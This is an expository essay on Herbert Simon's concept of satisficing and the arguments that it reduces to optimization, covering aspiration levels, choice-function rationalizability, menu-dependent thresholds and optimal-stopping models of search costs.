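# Satisficing and whether it reduces to optimization

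## Satisficing as Herbert Simon defined it

Satisficing means looking through the options and taking the first one that meets a set standard, instead of looking for the best. Herbert Simon, an American political scientist who later won the Nobel prize in economics, described the procedure in 1955 and named it in 1956. Dictionaries usually explain the word as a blend of "satisfy" and "suffice". Simon offered satisficing as an alternative to optimization, the usual model of rational choice in economics, in which a person chooses an option that scores highest on a stated objective among those available.

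Some economists replied that satisficing is not a real alternative to optimization. They argued that searching takes time and other resources, and once these are counted, stopping at a good-enough option can be the best choice. A simpler reply is that a person who accepts anything above a threshold is still maximizing something, even if only whether the option is above the threshold. If either reply is right, satisficing may be a form of optimization. This matters for interpreting human behaviour and for designing artificial agents, since some designers hope that a machine built to reach a good-enough score would pursue its goal less forcefully than one built to reach the highest.

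### What an optimizer does

Decision theory starts with a set of options, each of which leads to one or more possible outcomes. A utility function gives every outcome a number, higher for outcomes the person likes better. When the outcome is uncertain, the usual way to value an option is to multiply the value of each outcome by its probability and add the results, which gives the option's expected value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* uses a bet with even chances of losing 10 euros and winning 20. Its expected value is ½ × (−10) + ½ × 20 = 5 euros. If the chance of losing rises to two-thirds, the expected value drops to zero, so an optimizer who counts only the money prefers the first bet to the second.

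In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon stated the rule of maximizing expected payoff in general form. Let a be an option, S_a the set of outcomes it might lead to, P_a(s) the probability of outcome s, and V(s) its payoff. The optimizer picks the a for which the sum of P_a(s)·V(s) over S_a is largest. Simon also described two other classical rules. Under the max-min rule, the chooser picks the option whose worst outcome has the highest payoff, which requires no probabilities. Under the certainty rule, each option has one known outcome, and the chooser picks the option with the highest payoff. All three rules require the chooser to put a value on every option and pick the one with the highest value.

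A utility function can be either a calculation that someone carries out or a compact description of what they choose, and much of the later dispute comes from confusing the two. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1944 that if a person's preferences between bets meet a few consistency conditions, then some utility function exists whose expected value ranks the bets exactly as the person does. The person doesn't have to calculate anything. Economists of the period mostly settled for the descriptive reading. *Satisficing* (Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs, 2022) recounts Milton Friedman's 1953 argument that a theory's assumptions need only yield good enough predictions, whether or not they are realistic. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Simon thought rational choice theory was wrong to leave out the reasoning. He wanted a model of how people reach a choice.

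Such a model needs two parts that the classical rules lack: a search process for finding and examining options, and a stopping rule that determines when the search ends. Someone who already knows every option and its value needs neither.

### Good enough as a payoff

Simon began with what the classical rules require of a person making a choice. She must be able to say exactly what each option might lead to, put a payoff on every outcome, rank all the payoffs on one consistent scale, and usually attach probabilities as well. Simon's "first empirical proposition" was that there is no evidence that people do these computations, or can do them, when a choice is at all complex. He admitted that his own evidence that they don't was only introspection and what he called casual empiricism. He even allowed that the unconscious might be better at deciding than the conscious mind.

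Simon's first simplification was to reduce the payoff to two values, 1 for satisfactory and 0 for unsatisfactory. (A version with three values covers win, draw and loss.) A man selling a house might regard $15,000 as acceptable, anything above it as satisfactory and anything below it as unsatisfactory. That price is his aspiration level, the standard an option must meet to count as good enough. Simon took the term "aspiration level" from psychology, where, according to Artinger and colleagues, Tamara Dembo had used it in German in 1931 and Kurt Lewin in English in 1935.

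Simon himself raised the objection that any sensible seller would rather have $25,000 than $16,000, even though both prices are satisfactory. He answered that the offers may come one after another, so that the seller must take or refuse each before the next arrives. Alternatively, the seller's utility may flatten out so sharply above a certain price that a single step from 0 to 1 is a fair approximation to it.

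These answers differ greatly in how much they concede to optimization. If the step only approximates a finer utility curve, satisficing is a kind of rounding, and an optimizer has little to object to. When offers arrive one at a time, the seller can value $25,000 far above $16,000 and still accept $16,000, because nobody has offered $25,000 and perhaps nobody will. In this case the two-valued payoff is part of a stopping rule and need not describe what the seller wants.

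With a two-valued payoff, Simon could state a new decision rule in two steps. The chooser looks for a set of outcomes that are all satisfactory, then for an option whose possible outcomes all fall inside that set. Such an option guarantees a satisfactory result, but the standard is strict, since a single unsatisfactory possibility rules an option out. Simon's 1953 draft for the RAND Corporation, *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, contains two looser versions that he left out of the published paper. In one, the chooser accepts an option if its expected payoff reaches some level k. In the other, she accepts it if the probability of ending up below k is small enough. These rules can give different results for the bet above, which has even chances of −10 and +20 euros. If k is zero, the chooser refuses under the published rule because she might lose. Under the expected-payoff rule she accepts,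 since the expected payoff is 5 euros. Under the probability rule she accepts only if she can live with a one-in-two chance of a loss. All three are satisficing rules, and one uses the same expected value that an optimizer computes, so satisficing does not have to mean ignoring probabilities. Unlike an optimizer, the chooser compares each option with a fixed standard and never has to compare it with the other options.

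### Chess and linear programs

The two-valued payoff also saves work, which Simon illustrates mainly with chess. A player choosing White's 20th move cannot trace every continuation. Simon thought that good players proceed roughly as follows. The player has in mind some clearly won positions ten moves ahead, and picks a move that leads to one of them if Black cooperates. He then checks Black's other replies. If they also lead to positions he recognizes as won, he plays the move; otherwise he tries another. Because he is looking for a good move, he doesn't need a scale fine enough to rank all moves from best to worst.

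Simon tried this procedure on two middle-game chess positions. With roughly thirty legal moves a turn, a sequence of sixteen moves, eight by each player, allows about 10^24 legal lines of play. He had to examine fewer than 100 of them in each position.

The number comes from a rough trial by one man on two positions. In the 1953 draft he describes two "combinations" about eight moves long, presumably the same pair. A combination is a forcing sequence, in which the opponent has few sensible replies, so the saving is probably larger there than in a quiet position. Simon himself said that the method helps only if a player can recognize a decent share of the won positions as clearly won.

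In chess, a forced win already has the highest payoff, so a player who stops at the first one he finds avoids further search and loses nothing. Satisficing in Simon's sense therefore need not produce a worse result than optimizing, and in this case someone who looked only at results could not tell the two apart.

Linear programming illustrates the same point more generally. In a linear program, a planner chooses quantities within limits expressed as linear inequalities. For instance, a mobilization plan may not use more workers or steel than the economy has. A plan that respects all the limits is feasible, and the optimal plan is the feasible one with the highest payoff. Planners treat testing for feasibility and finding the optimum as separate computations, and Simon observed that a satisficer needs only the first. She adds one more inequality, payoff ≥ k, and looks for any plan that meets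 all the limits. Once she finds one, she has no reason to check whether a better plan exists.

Simon thought that looking for a plan that scores at least k might do for all practical purposes, provided that k is set reasonably. If k is too high, no plan passes, and if it is too low, nearly every plan does. Satisficing is close to optimizing here, because a planner who keeps raising k until no plan passes will close in on the optimum using only feasibility tests. In this setting, whether she is satisficing depends on whether she stops at the first plan that passes.

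With a two-valued payoff, once a chooser has found an option certain to be satisfactory, more information cannot lead to a better one, because no payoff is higher than 1. Simon remarked in a footnote that the chooser therefore does not have to estimate what more information would cost. The stopping rule, as he wrote it, contains no term for search cost, the cost of finding or examining one more option.

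### Several standards at once

The classical theory needs a single scale so that any two outcomes can be ranked. But a person comparing jobs cares about salary, climate, prestige and how pleasant the work is, and may have no exchange rate between them. Simon next replaced the single payoff with a list, V_1, V_2 and so on, with one entry for each attribute, and gave each its own standard k_i. An option is satisfactory if V_i ≥ k_i for every i. Giarlotta and Petralia (2024), in *Simon's bounded rationality*, restate this in modern notation and point out that the entries can also stand for the members of a group, each of whom must find the result acceptable.

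Under this rule, a high score on one attribute cannot make up for a failure on another. A job in an unbearable climate is ruled out, whatever it pays. In standard economics, the person would draw indifference curves, which fix how much salary makes up for how much bad weather, and then maximize. Simon's chooser doesn't have to work out these trade-offs. For the same reason, if two jobs are both acceptable but one pays more and the other is in a nicer place, there may be no fact about which is better. This reason for satisficing is separate from limited computing power, because a faster brain would get through more chess positions, but speed alone would not give it an exchange rate between salary and weather.

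### Search, and how the standard moves

Several options may be satisfactory, or none may be. To handle the first case, Simon noted that people tend to examine options one at a time, and he took the first satisfactory one to be the choice. The same person with the same standards can therefore end up with a different house if the houses come up in a different order. When circumstances determine the order, as they do for a seller receiving offers, the model gives a definite prediction. But in cases like chess, the chooser determines the order. Simon admitted that he had no theory of which option would come up first there, so he could not say which one the player would choose.

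Simon let the aspiration level change to deal with cases where no option is satisfactory. It rises when the person finds satisfactory options easily and falls when they are hard to find. Over a series of choices, lowering the level eventually makes some option satisfactory, while raising it leaves few that qualify. Simon rightly called this a "vague principle", since he gave no formula for how fast the level moves or for what counts as easy. Even sympathetic readers fill in the details differently. Giarlotta and Petralia, for example, describe a seller who raises her minimum price after a run of offers that come close to it without reaching it. By Simon's wording, those offers were unsatisfactory, so her minimum should fall if it changes at all.

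Artinger and colleagues summarize the model as a short procedure. The decision-maker sets an aspiration level and searches until an option meets it. If none does within a fixed period, she changes the level by a fixed amount and keeps searching. Suppose a seller sets her level at $20,000 and lowers it by $1,000 after every three refusals. She refuses offers of $16,500, $18,600 and $17,000, and drops to $19,000. She then refuses $17,500, $18,200 and $16,000, and drops to $18,000. The next offer is $18,300, and she takes it. She never needed to know how offers are distributed or what another week of waiting would cost.

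She has also sold for less than the $18,600 she turned down. Artinger and colleagues report that Simon later preferred "best so far" to "good enough" as a summary of satisficing. The phrase fits when there is a single scale and a fixed standard, since every earlier option fell below the standard and the chosen one did not. It stops being true when the standard falls and the seller cannot go back to an earlier offer.

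Simon distinguished the options that exist from the options a person considers. Someone who finds nothing satisfactory can lower her standard, consider more options, or both. *Modeling Managerial Search Behavior based on Simon's Concept of Satisficing* (2021) builds on this part of Simon's paper and treats the two adjustments as possible substitutes or complements. In Simon's account, the more persistent a chooser is, the more she widens her search and the less she lowers her standard. He included an anecdote about giving students and friends a problem by the economist Franco Modigliani. The problem concerned a hot-dog stand, and one option promised either a very large profit or ruin, with odds that nobody could compute. The people he asked were extremely reluctant to stay within the options given and kept trying to invent safer ones.

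### The foraging organism of 1956

Simon introduced the word "satisfice" in 1956 in *Rational Choice and the Structure of the Environment*, a sequel for psychologists to his 1955 paper, which does not use the word. The sequel turned from the limits of the chooser to the environment in which choices are made. His example was a very simple organism that has to find what it needs to survive. According to Artinger and colleagues, the organism has very limited cognitive abilities and relies on satisficing alone, but it can stay alive with a rule well adapted to its surroundings. Simon described a satisficing path as one along which the organism can meet all its needs at some specified level. The path does not have to be the shortest or the richest.

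How little mental capacity the organism needs depends on its environment. *Simon's satisficing forager model on a lattice*, a loose computer version, places the forager on a grid where resources are fairly rare, and its success there depends on vision and on moving fairly directly. Miłkowski (2016), in *Models of Environment*, points out that Simon himself saw the similarity between his account and the robots of Grey Walter, an early builder of simple self-navigating machines. Simon's organism is a constructed case. It shows that a creature can get by without optimizing in a suitable environment, but not whether real animals work this way or whether an optimizer would do better in the same place.

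Simon argued that people lack the knowledge and computing power that optimization requires, so a realistic theory should describe procedures they could actually carry out. He did not claim that people always satisfice. In *Satisficing* (2018), a dictionary entry reprinted after his death, he granted that satisficing may describe actual choices better than optimizing theory does but predicts less.

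### Three ways of saying that satisficing is really optimization

Later writers, and at times Simon himself, also used "satisficing" for any decision that does not involve optimizing. In that sense, the claim that satisficing is really optimization is false by definition. The claim is worth discussing only in the narrower sense, where satisficing means ending a search at the first option that meets a set standard, as the seller does by accepting the first offer of $15,000 or more. Even in that sense, people have meant at least three different things by the claim.

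One claim, redescription, is that the seller's choices maximize some utility function, though perhaps not the one she would have named. If every price from $15,000 up has a utility of 1 and every lower price has a utility of 0, then each time she accepts or refuses an offer, she does what that function ranks highest. If her minimum were $5,000, a function with its cutoff there would fit her choices equally well. Redescription is a claim about how an observer can represent a pattern of choices, not about whether her minimum is well chosen or what she was thinking.

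The cost-inclusive reduction is more demanding. On this view, the seller really is interested in money, and her stopping point maximizes the price she gets minus the cost of searching. For a given search cost and a known distribution of offers, the optimal aspiration level is the reservation value, and a seller who sets hers well above or below it is not maximizing. Simon recognized this possibility, and in an appendix he calculated an optimal acceptance price for a house. He wrote that if payoffs and the cost of finding options could go on one scale, one could speak of an optimal degree of persistence. His objection was that the chooser does not generally know these costs and has no weights for combining the different parts of the payoff. This bears on whether she could calculate the optimal level, but she might still reach it through habit or experience, and experiments can test whether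 people do.

The choice-of-method reduction is the claim that an optimizer choosing how to decide would choose satisficing if it counted deliberation cost (the time, effort or computation that thinking takes). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes an example of such a cost from the statistician Leonard Savage: a person betting on a remote digit of π would, by the strict theory, have to compute the digit, even if the computing cost more than the prize. Simon also left room for this claim. He wrote that adjusting the aspiration level might itself be rational in some wider sense, and that comparing two procedures usually requires a broader standard that covers both. In a footnote he suggested survival value as one such standard, in which case natural selection could have picked the procedure without the organism ever having optimized.

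Evidence for one of these claims is often no evidence for the others. Finding a utility function that fits the seller's choices does not show that $15,000 was the right threshold given her costs. Even if it was the wrong threshold, satisficing may still have been the right method. Suppose the reservation value was $16,000 and her lower threshold lost her a few hundred dollars on average. If learning this would have taken a $2,000 market survey, the optimal method would have been to guess.

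## Describing a satisficer as a maximizer of a different utility function

Describing a satisficer as a maximizer requires only a utility function that fits what the satisficer does. For the house seller, a function that works assigns 1 to any offer at or above her price and 0 to any offer below it. Finding such a function is harder when outcomes are uncertain, or when a single function has to fit a person's choices from many different sets of options.

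### Maximizing the chance of success

Suppose an option leads to a satisfactory outcome with probability p. Under Simon's two-valued payoff, also called a step utility function, the option's expected utility is p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p. Maximizing expected utility therefore means maximizing the probability of a satisfactory outcome. In 1968 the economist Karl Borch proposed a model of a decision maker who minimizes the probability of bankruptcy. Artinger and colleagues point out that this is the same computation as maximizing the expected value of Simon's step function, with solvency as the aspiration level.

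Borch's decision maker does not fully match Simon's. Simon's published rule accepts an option only if every possible outcome is satisfactory. If one gamble has a 90% chance of success and another has a 50% chance, Borch's decision maker takes the first, while Simon's refuses both and keeps looking.

### Three agents with a target of 10

An agent that "satisfices at k" under risk could be following any of three rules. Let U be the utility of the outcome.

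- A probability maximizer picks the option with the highest chance that U ≥ k.
- A capped maximizer picks the option with the highest expected value of min(U, k), the smaller of U and k, so that utility beyond k adds nothing.
- A threshold satisficer accepts any option whose expected utility is at least k. This is the expected-payoff rule from Simon's 1953 draft.

With k = 10, four options separate them:

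| Option | Expected utility | Chance that U ≥ 10 | Expected min(U, 10) | Threshold satisficer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: 10 for sure | 10 | 1 | 10 | accepts |
| B: 90% chance of 100, otherwise 0 | 90 | 0.9 | 9 | accepts |
| C: 12 for sure | 12 | 1 | 10 | accepts |
| D: 9.5 for sure | 9.5 | 0 | 9.5 | refuses |

Given A, B and C, a plain maximizer of expected utility takes B. The probability maximizer and the capped maximizer reject B and are indifferent between A and C, while the threshold satisficer accepts all three. If only B and D are available, the probability maximizer takes B, because it values 9.5 no more than any other failure. The capped maximizer takes D, because 9.5 is nearly as good as 10 and B has a one-in-ten chance of yielding nothing.

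It is hard to believe that a person would be indifferent between 10 and 12, and Artinger and colleagues call such models coarse for this reason. They describe a fix by Diecidue and van de Ven (2008), who keep an ordinary utility function and add a bonus μ times the probability of success, minus a penalty λ times the probability of failure. If we use U from the table as the ordinary utility, A scores 10 + μ, C scores 12 + μ and B scores 90 + 0.9μ − 0.1λ. C now always scores higher than A, but it scores higher than B only if μ + λ is more than 780. Such an agent cares about reaching the target but will accept some risk of missing it for a large enough gain.

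The probability maximizer and the capped maximizer choose the option with the highest score, so they are already optimizers, though with unusual objectives. Only the threshold satisficer judges each option against a fixed standard, and its behaviour is harder to redescribe as maximization. Suppose it is indifferent among all the options it accepts. A utility function v over outcomes would then have to give every accepted option the same expected value and every refused option a lower one. The agent accepts 100 for sure. It also accepts a 10% chance of 100 and otherwise 0, because the expected utility exactly meets its threshold of 10. Equal expected values require v(100) = 0.1 × v(100) + 0.9 × v(0), which is true only if v(100) = v(0). But the agent refuses 0 for sure, so no such v exists. One can still assign 1 to each accepted gamble as a whole and 0 to each refused one, but this only restates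 the agent's rule.

The threshold rule doesn't specify which acceptable option the agent takes, so it is an assumption that the agent is indifferent among them. The agent might take B every time and look like a plain maximizer. It might even accept a plan to rebuild itself as a maximizer, if the plan's expected utility reached 10.

A maximizer can also be described as a target-seeker. Bordley and LiCalzi (2000), in *Decision analysis using targets instead of utility functions*, showed that Savage's axioms, a standard justification for maximizing expected utility, equally imply that one should maximize the probability of meeting an uncertain target. Suppose the target is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 100 and doesn't depend on the option chosen. Then A meets it with probability 0.10, C with probability 0.12 and B with probability 0.90. These probabilities are the plain maximizer's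 expected utilities divided by 100, so the ranking is the same. *On Equivalent Target-Oriented Formulations for Multiattribute Utility* confirms the equivalence for a single attribute such as money, if utility is bounded and never falls as the attribute rises, but finds that it can fail when there are several attributes. Within those limits, such translations support the claim that maximizers are really target-seekers as much as the claim that target-seekers are really maximizers.

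### Choices that fit a ranking

Without risk, describing a person as a maximizer requires that their choices from different menus fit one ranking of the options. Osborne and Rubinstein (2023), in *Models in Microeconomic Theory*, define a choice function as a rule that picks one option from every possible menu. They call it rationalizable if some ranking places the option picked from each menu above all the others on that menu. This is a demanding test. Three options allow 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 choice functions (one menu of three and three menus of two), and only six are rationalizable, one for each ranking. With four options, only 24 of 20,736 are rationalizable.

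Osborne and Rubinstein define a condition called property α. If a person picks an option from a menu, she must still pick it after some of the other options are removed. For a finite set of options, a choice function has this property exactly when it can be described as picking the highest-ranked option from every menu, according to some fixed ranking.

A satisficer's choices can be described as maximizing a ranking if the search order and the standard for "good enough" are fixed. Ariel Rubinstein gave this result in his 1998 book *Modeling Bounded Rationality*, and the proof constructs the ranking. For example, an employer interviews candidates in alphabetical order and hires the first who is good enough, or the last one if nobody is. Her ranking has the good-enough candidates at the top in interview order, and the rest below them in reverse interview order.

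Suppose the candidates' qualities are Adams 5, Baker 8, Clark 9 and Davis 4, and the employer's standard is 7. The ranking is Baker, Clark, Davis, Adams. From the full list she hires Baker. If Baker withdraws, she hires Clark. If only Adams and Davis apply, neither is good enough and she ends up with Davis, who ranks above Adams. She also hires the highest-ranked candidate from every other shortlist. Yet the ranking puts Baker above Clark and Davis above Adams, even though the employer thinks Clark is better than Baker and Adams is better than Davis.

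In the lecture slides *Search and Satisficing*, Dean (2017) draws the same conclusion about a car buyer who goes back for the best car if none is good enough. Only the bottom of the ranking changes, where unsatisfactory cars are now ranked by quality.

The converse also holds. For any strict ranking, a satisficer who finds every option good enough and always examines them from the top of the ranking down will choose exactly as a maximizer of that ranking would. Satisficing with a fixed order and standard therefore allows the same choice functions as maximizing a strict ranking, so choices from menus can never be evidence for one over the other.

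### When the order or the standard changes

Suppose the employer hires the first candidate who meets her standard, and her personnel office schedules interviews in alphabetical order when there are two candidates and in reverse order when there are more. If only Baker and Clark apply, she hires Baker, whom she sees first. If Davis applies as well, she sees Davis first, turns him down, and hires Clark. No single ranking of the candidates fits both choices, because they put Baker and Clark in opposite orders, although her standard and her opinion of each candidate have stayed the same.

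A standard that changes during the search causes the same problem even when the order of options is fixed. Consider a house seller who starts with a standard of $18,000, lowers it by $1,000 after each refusal, and must take the last offer if she has refused all the others. She receives offers of $15,000, $17,000 and $16,500, in that order. She refuses $15,000, lowers her standard to $17,000 and takes the second offer. If the $15,000 offer had never come, her standard would still have been $18,000, so she would have refused $17,000 and ended up with $16,500. Removing an offer she didn't take changes her choice, which violates property α. Simon's aspiration levels fall when satisfactory options are hard to find, so Rubinstein's result does not always apply to his full model.

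A defender of redescription can reply by redefining the options. Osborne and Rubinstein retell a story by Luce and Raiffa (1957) about a diner who chooses salmon over steak, then switches to steak on hearing that the restaurant also serves snails and frog's legs, which he detests. No ranking of the four dishes fits both choices. But the diner takes the longer menu as a sign of a better kitchen, so he now expects a better steak than the one he turned down, and a ranking that treats good steak and poor steak as different options does fit.

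The employer can be described as a maximizer in the same way if "Clark, interviewed second" and "Clark, interviewed first" count as different options. Suppose a good-enough candidate in position i has the value 100 − i, and any other candidate has the value i. On every shortlist of fewer than 50 people, the first good-enough candidate then has the highest value, or the last candidate does if none is good enough. The diner had a reason to care about the difference between the two steaks, but the employer doesn't care about interview slots, so the numbers fit her choices only because they encode her stopping rule.

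Economists sometimes argue that people whose choices fit no ranking would lose money as a result. Osborne and Rubinstein show how a manipulator could exploit any violation of property α. The manipulator would charge the employer to swap Clark for Baker when those two are the options, then charge her again to swap back when Davis is also available. Osborne and Rubinstein leave the reader to judge how persuasive this argument is. It seems weak against a satisficer, because it assumes that she would pay for each swap. An employer who already has a good-enough candidate has stopped looking and has no reason to pay for another.

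### Choosing from lists

A theory of choice can account for the order in which options appear. In *A model of choice from lists*, Rubinstein and Salant (2006) replace menus with lists, so the same options in a different order make a different choice problem. Their main condition, partition independence, requires that choosing from a whole list give the same result as cutting the list in two, choosing from each part, and then choosing between the two winners in their original order. They prove that a choice rule meets this condition exactly when deleting an unchosen item never changes the choice.

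They also prove that a chooser satisfies partition independence exactly when her choices maximize a ranking that may contain ties and, within each group of tied options, she always picks the first or always picks the last. Satisficing with a fixed standard fits this form. The satisfactory options tie at the top, and the chooser picks the first of them, or the last of the remaining options, which tie at the bottom, if none is satisfactory.

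Rubinstein and Salant show that the ranking and the tie-breaking rule are unique. A strict ranking fits only if order never matters, so an observer who sees the employer choose from lists in every order can rule out the ranking Baker, Clark, Davis, Adams, because the employer hires Clark whenever Clark comes before Baker. The only description left is Simon's two-valued payoff plus a rule for ties. The payoff alone doesn't predict whom she hires, because Baker and Clark both get 1. The prediction also needs the tie-breaking rule, which just restates that she stops at the first good-enough candidate.

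Some simple stopping rules don't fit even this looser form. In one of Rubinstein and Salant's examples, a chooser goes through a list for as long as the options improve, stops at the first decline, and takes the best so far. From offers of $16,000, $15,000 and $18,000, she takes $16,000. If we split the list after the second offer, she takes $16,000 from the first part and $18,000 from the second, and then $18,000 from those two. The seller with the falling standard doesn't fit the form either, since deleting an offer she had refused changed her choice.

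In *Procedural Analysis of Choice Rules with Applications to Bounded Rationality*, Salant models the chooser as a simple machine and measures a rule's complexity by the smallest number of internal states the machine needs to carry it out. He proves that any rule less complex than utility maximization produces framing effects, meaning that choices depend on how the options are presented, such as their order. Holding the order fixed can therefore make a simpler procedure look like maximization.

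### A standard that depends on the menu

Tyson's *Axiomatic Foundations for Satisficing Behavior* (2005) lets the standard vary from menu to menu. The theory also appeared in a second working paper, *Cognitive Constraints, Contraction Consistency, and the Satisficing Criterion* (2007), and in a journal in 2008. In the theory, an option x is acceptable on menu A if f(x) ≥ θ(A), where f is one fixed utility function and θ(A) is a threshold no higher than the best utility available. If θ(A) always equals the best utility available, only the best options are acceptable, so maximizing is a special case of satisficing, the reverse of the usual reduction.

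Tyson explains the thresholds by limited perception. The chooser has preferences but may fail to notice some of them when the choice is complicated. If she notices a preference between two options on a large menu, she also notices it on any smaller menu that contains both, but the reverse does not always hold. In Tyson's example, options w, x, y and z have utilities 0, 1, 2 and 3. When all four are available, the chooser notices only that w is worse than the rest, so x, y and z are all acceptable and the threshold is 1. When w is removed, she notices that z is better than x and y, and the threshold rises to 3. No single utility function is maximized by exactly the acceptable options on both menus, because x would need the same utility as z on the first menu and a lower utility than z on the second.

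Tyson drops a version of property α for sets of acceptable options but keeps Strong Expansion, the other axiom behind maximization. He adds Base Acyclicity, which property α would have implied and which rules out circular pairwise choices, such as x over y, y over z and z over x. Under Strong Expansion, if a menu grows and any option from the old menu is acceptable on the new one, then every option that was acceptable before must remain acceptable. With these axioms, the threshold can rise when a menu grows only if it rises above everything on the old menu. The theory therefore rules out some behaviour, although it allows more than maximization does. It doesn't predict which of several acceptable options the chooser takes, and Tyson suggests that advertising, for example, could determine this.

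### What a redescription explains

Without further restrictions, either theory can fit anyone's choices. Osborne and Rubinstein require a unique best option because otherwise a person who is indifferent among all options would count as a maximizer whatever she picked. Satisficing has the same weakness if nobody observes the search. Dean notes that one can then assume every option was good enough and the person happened to look first at the one she took. *Economic Insights from “Neuroeconomic” Data* (Caplin and Dean, 2008) makes the same point about any model in which people search for a while and then take the best option found. It proposes recording provisional choices as well as final ones, which makes such models testable.

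Giarlotta and Petralia argue that a theory permitting nearly all behaviour is useless for experiments. They discuss a measure from the economist Reinhard Selten that subtracts the share of possible outcomes a theory allows from the share of observations it gets right. Universal indifference allows every outcome, so it gets every observation right and scores 100% − 100% = 0.

People's choices sometimes fit no strict ranking. Osborne and Rubinstein report an online experiment in which about 1,300 people answered each of two questions about cameras. When the choice was between camera A, with a better rating, and camera B, with more megapixels, 52% chose B. When the choice also included camera C, which was worse than B on both counts, 68% chose B. No population of people with strict rankings could produce this result, because anyone who picks B from all three would also pick B from the pair.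 Nor could a population of satisficers with fixed standards and fixed search orders. Random search orders don't change this, since Rubinstein and Salant show that adding options to the menu never makes such satisficers more likely to choose an existing option. The experiment therefore counts against both theories and doesn't help decide between them.

When a ranking fits a person's choices, it summarizes them compactly and predicts what she will take from a new menu under the same conditions. It is less useful once conditions change. If the employer either reverses her interview order or raises her standard to 9, she will hire Clark from the full list, but the ranking Baker, Clark, Davis, Adams still predicts Baker. An observer who knows only the ranking has to build a new one after each change, whereas someone who knows her rule can predict both hires.

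We also can't infer what the employer wants from the ranking. By Osborne and Rubinstein's definition, even a person who always picks the option that causes her the most pain is rational. Baker ranks first, though the employer would rate Clark higher if she interviewed both. Whether she should have kept looking depends on how much time and money another interview would take and how good the remaining candidates are likely to be, but the ranking is constructed without using either.

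## When search costs make a good-enough rule optimal

Whether a house seller should accept an offer of $16,000 depends on what she can expect to get if she refuses it, after subtracting the cost of searching further. The cost-inclusive reduction, which treats satisficing as optimization once search costs are counted, rests on this comparison. The reduction holds under certain assumptions, but only if her minimum acceptable price is set at one particular level.

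### Selling a house by a deadline

In the appendix to his 1955 paper, Simon worked out that level himself. His seller sets an acceptance price each day. She takes the highest offer above it or, if there is none, keeps the house and sets a new price the next day. Simon assumed that she knows how likely every possible offer is on every future day, and looked for the prices that maximize the expected sale price. He found that today's acceptance price should equal the expected sale price if she refuses today and sets her prices optimally from tomorrow on. If she set it lower, she would sometimes accept an offer worth less than waiting, and if she set it higher, she would sometimes refuse one worth more.

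This rule defines today's acceptance price in terms of tomorrow's, so the calculation needs a starting point. Simon assumed that the seller is certain to sell by some final day, and worked backwards from that day. Suppose she has three days and gets one offer a day, equally likely to be anywhere from $10,000 to $20,000, and any offer she refuses is gone. On day 3 she accepts anything, which brings $15,000 on average. On day 2 she should therefore accept $15,000 or more. Half of all offers are at least that high, and those average $17,500, so before seeing the day 2 offer she expects ½ × 17,500 + ½ × 15,000 = $16,250. That is her acceptance price for day 1. By the same arithmetic, she expects about $16,953 from the three days.

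If she could look at all three offers before choosing, she would get $17,500 on average. She can't, so her best strategy is a stopping rule made up of a series of good-enough standards. She loses little if those standards are slightly wrong. If she asks for $15,000 on both of the first two days, she expects $16,875, only $78 less than the optimum. If she asks for $18,000 on both days, she loses about $513.

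The seller in this example pays nothing for an offer. Stopping early makes sense because refused offers lapse and she is running out of days. If buyers kept their offers open, she would wait for all three and take the highest, as in ordinary optimization.

The method is older than Simon's paper. Ferguson (1989), in *Who Solved the Secretary Problem?*, traces it to a lottery puzzle that the mathematician Arthur Cayley published in 1875. A player draws a ticket and may keep it or draw another in its place, up to a fixed number of draws. If the tickets are worth 1, 2, 3 and 4 pounds and the player has two draws, he should keep a 3 or a 4 and otherwise draw again. In 1956 Moser solved a version in which the prizes are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the player expects E with some number of draws left, he expects (1 + E²)/2 with one more. Starting from zero, this gives 0.5, 0.625 and 0.695,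 which are the house seller's figures on a different scale. With ten days instead of three, she should start at about $18,500. Katriel (2025), in *The Cayley-Moser problem with Poissonian arrival of offers*, finds that the best policy is easier to calculate when offers arrive at random times before the deadline, because it then follows from a simple differential equation.

### Stigler's fixed sample

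In *The Economics of Information* (1961), the economist George Stigler included the cost of searching in the buyer's decision. He started from the fact that sellers charge different prices for the same thing. In February 1959, 27 Chicago dealers quoted prices from $2,350 to $2,515 for identical Chevrolets. A buyer can find a lower price by asking more dealers, but each inquiry takes time and saves less than the one before.

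Stigler illustrated this with a market in which half the sellers charge $2 and half charge $3. A buyer who asks one seller pays $2.50 on average. The expected lowest price is $2.25 with two sellers, $2.125 with three and $2.0625 with four. Stigler's rule is to keep asking sellers until the next one would save less than it costs to ask. If asking costs 10 cents, the buyer should ask three, because the third saves 12.5 cents and the fourth would save only 6.25. Including 30 cents for the search, she pays $2.425 on average.

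Stigler's buyer accounts for search costs but doesn't satisfice, because she decides in advance how many sellers to ask, asks them all, and takes the lowest price. Half the time the first seller quotes $2, the lowest price there is, and she still pays 20 cents to ask two more. On average, a buyer who stops as soon as she hears $2 makes two inquiries and pays $2.20 in all. Search costs therefore lead to satisficing only if the searcher can decide after each offer whether to go on. Looking back on the paper, Stigler (1984) acknowledged that he had chosen a fixed sample over the sequential approach that most later economists preferred.

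### One offer at a time

In 1960 and 1961, several mathematicians solved the sequential problem with a search cost. The economist John McCall applied their results to unemployment in *Economics of Information and Job Search* (1970). In his simplest model, a worker pays a cost c for each job offer. The offers are independent draws from a distribution she knows, and she can keep drawing as long as she likes.

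Let X be the next offer, and let a be the net amount she expects from searching optimally. If she searches once more, she pays c and sees X. She then either takes X or goes on searching, which is worth a. This gives

a = E[max(X, a)] − c,

where E means the expected value. Subtracting a from both sides and rearranging gives

c = E[max(X − a, 0)].

The right-hand side is the average amount by which one more offer would beat a, counting the gain as zero for offers below a. The worker should accept any offer of at least a, called the reservation value, because a is what she gives up by stopping. Each positive search cost has only one reservation value, since the right-hand side shrinks steadily towards zero as a rises.

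The worker never has a reason to change this standard. After she refuses an offer, the next one comes from the same distribution at the same cost, and she has as much time as before. She can't recover what she has already spent, whether she stops or not. *Applications. Markov Models*, a chapter on such problems, shows that being able to go back to earlier offers makes no difference either, because an offer that was too low when she first saw it is still too low.

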